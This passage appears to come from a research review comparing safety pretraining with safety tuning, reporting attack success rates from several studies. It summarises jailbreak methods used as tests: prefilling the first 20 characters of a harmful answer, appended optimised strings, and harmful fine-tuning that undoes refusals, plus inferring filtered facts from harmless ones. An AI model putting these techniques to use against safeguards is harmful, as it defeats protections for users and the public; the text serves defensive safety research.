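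Maini and colleagues extended the approach to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request, and wrote articles that draw moral lessons from them. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages. They then instruction-tuned both the resulting model and an ordinary one with safety examples, and afterward fine-tuned both on GSM8K, which is unrelated to safety. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer.

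| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After safety tuning | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 8.4% |

After safety tuning, safety pretraining appears redundant. The model pretrained without safety data has caught up, as it should if safety tuning can substitute for safety pretraining. The contrast between safety tuning and safety pretraining is about −33 points, but this is only approximate because the base models had to complete harmful text while the tuned models answered requests. The substitution lasted only until the models were trained further. Once both had learned some school mathematics, a gap of 30 points returned. Scores on the test after safety tuning were at the floor, so the test could not measure how firmly each model had learned to refuse.

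The tag gives a more direct comparison of the two stages. After the GSM8K fine-tuning, about 8% of attacks succeeded when the tag was present from pretraining on, compared with about 30% when it was introduced only during instruction tuning. Without the tag, adding the other ingredients one after another lowered the success rate from 38.8% to 33.6% with the rewritten pages, then to 25.1% with the refusals and 20.0% with the moral lessons. Because the ingredients were added in a fixed order, these drops don't measure what each would contribute alone.

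Training only on the safest web pages raised the rate to 43.8%. Filtering hurt here, whereas removing discussion of AI helped Tice and colleagues' models. This may be because a model needs examples of harmful requests to recognise them, but does not need stories about AIs deceiving people.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why filtering falls short, which is that a model can work out dangerous answers from harmless statements. The researchers trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects. A model that had read only that a certain drug causes heart failure could often be made to answer the reverse question, which drug causes heart failure, even though the filter had removed every text that answered it.

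Their remedy is to insert a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. The text ends after an unsafe passage, so the model learns to stop there. The same verdicts can be added to SFT answers. Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of pretraining and SFT, each with and without verdicts, on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The figures below show how often, in percent, the model complied when an attacker wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let it continue.

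| | No verdicts in SFT | Verdicts in SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No verdicts in pretraining | 64.2 | 17.7 |
| Verdicts in pretraining | 65.5 | 7.5 |

The contrast in attacks resisted is $92.5-34.5-82.3+35.8=+11.5$ points. The verdicts in pretraining did not help by themselves, but they more than halved the remaining failures when SFT used the same format. The pretraining verdicts and SFT in that format are therefore complementary on both an absolute and a proportional scale. In an add-one-in test, the pretraining verdicts would have looked useless. The contrast was also positive, at about +3 and +30 points, for two sets of attacks that append an optimised string to the request.

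Li and colleagues suggest that SFT without verdicts differs too much from the pretraining text for the model to keep the habit. Pretraining with verdicts also seems to improve them, since the model with verdicts in both stages caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model with verdicts only in SFT.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can still undo the behaviour. After such fine-tuning, more than 75% of attacks succeeded against the model of Maini and colleagues. The figure was 79.5% for the model with verdicts in both stages, but it fell to 7% when the developer mixed some of the original SFT data into the fine-tuning and prompted the model to begin with a verdict.

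### Which results support redundancy

The table classifies the main results. It counts an ingredient as a substitute only if the model without it caught up at least partly.

| Study | Ingredients varied | Interaction contrast | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents and post-training | −6.9 | Slight washing out |
| Tice and colleagues | Misaligned documents and post-training | +20.3 | Complementarity |
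| Tice and colleagues | Filtering and aligned documents, after post-training | −7.8 | Substitution |
| OpenAI | Documents and reasoning training | Not measurable | Washing out or no transfer, on distant tests |
| Akter and colleagues | Reasoning data and more SFT | Missing a score | Partial substitution |
| Akter and colleagues | Reasoning data and reinforcement learning | −2.0 | Advantage persists |
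| Zhang and colleagues | Coverage in pretraining and reinforcement learning | Varies with coverage | Complementarity, then substitution |
| Qu | 300 combined examples and reinforcement learning | +23.7 and −44.7 | Complementarity in Qwen3, substitution in Gemma |
| Maini and colleagues | Safety data and safety tuning | About −33 | Substitution until further training |
| Li and colleagues | Verdicts in pretraining and in SFT | +11.5 | Complementarity |

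The word problems give the clearest support for redundancy between pretraining and post-training, because Zhang and colleagues knew exactly what the base model had seen. Reinforcement learning stopped extending what the model could solve once pretraining had covered the task. The safety-tuning result shows a weaker redundancy, which holds for ordinary requests but not for what happens to the model afterwards. Filtering and aligned documents overlap slightly, but both belong to pretraining.

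If a team removes some pretraining data and sees no change in the finished model, later training may have washed out what that data taught. Post-training erased part of the effect of the late alignment documents in this way, although it did little to improve the ordinary model. Scoring only the finished models would not reveal this, so a team also needs to score the models before post-training.

The original question is about ordinary assistant dialogue in the pretraining data of a model that then goes through RLHF, and none of these experiments varies it. The closest ingredient tested is the refusal dialogues of Maini and colleagues, which were one part of a larger package. Most conditions also have only one pretraining run. Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 each, so four conditions with three runs each would cost about $420,000, not including any test on a larger model.
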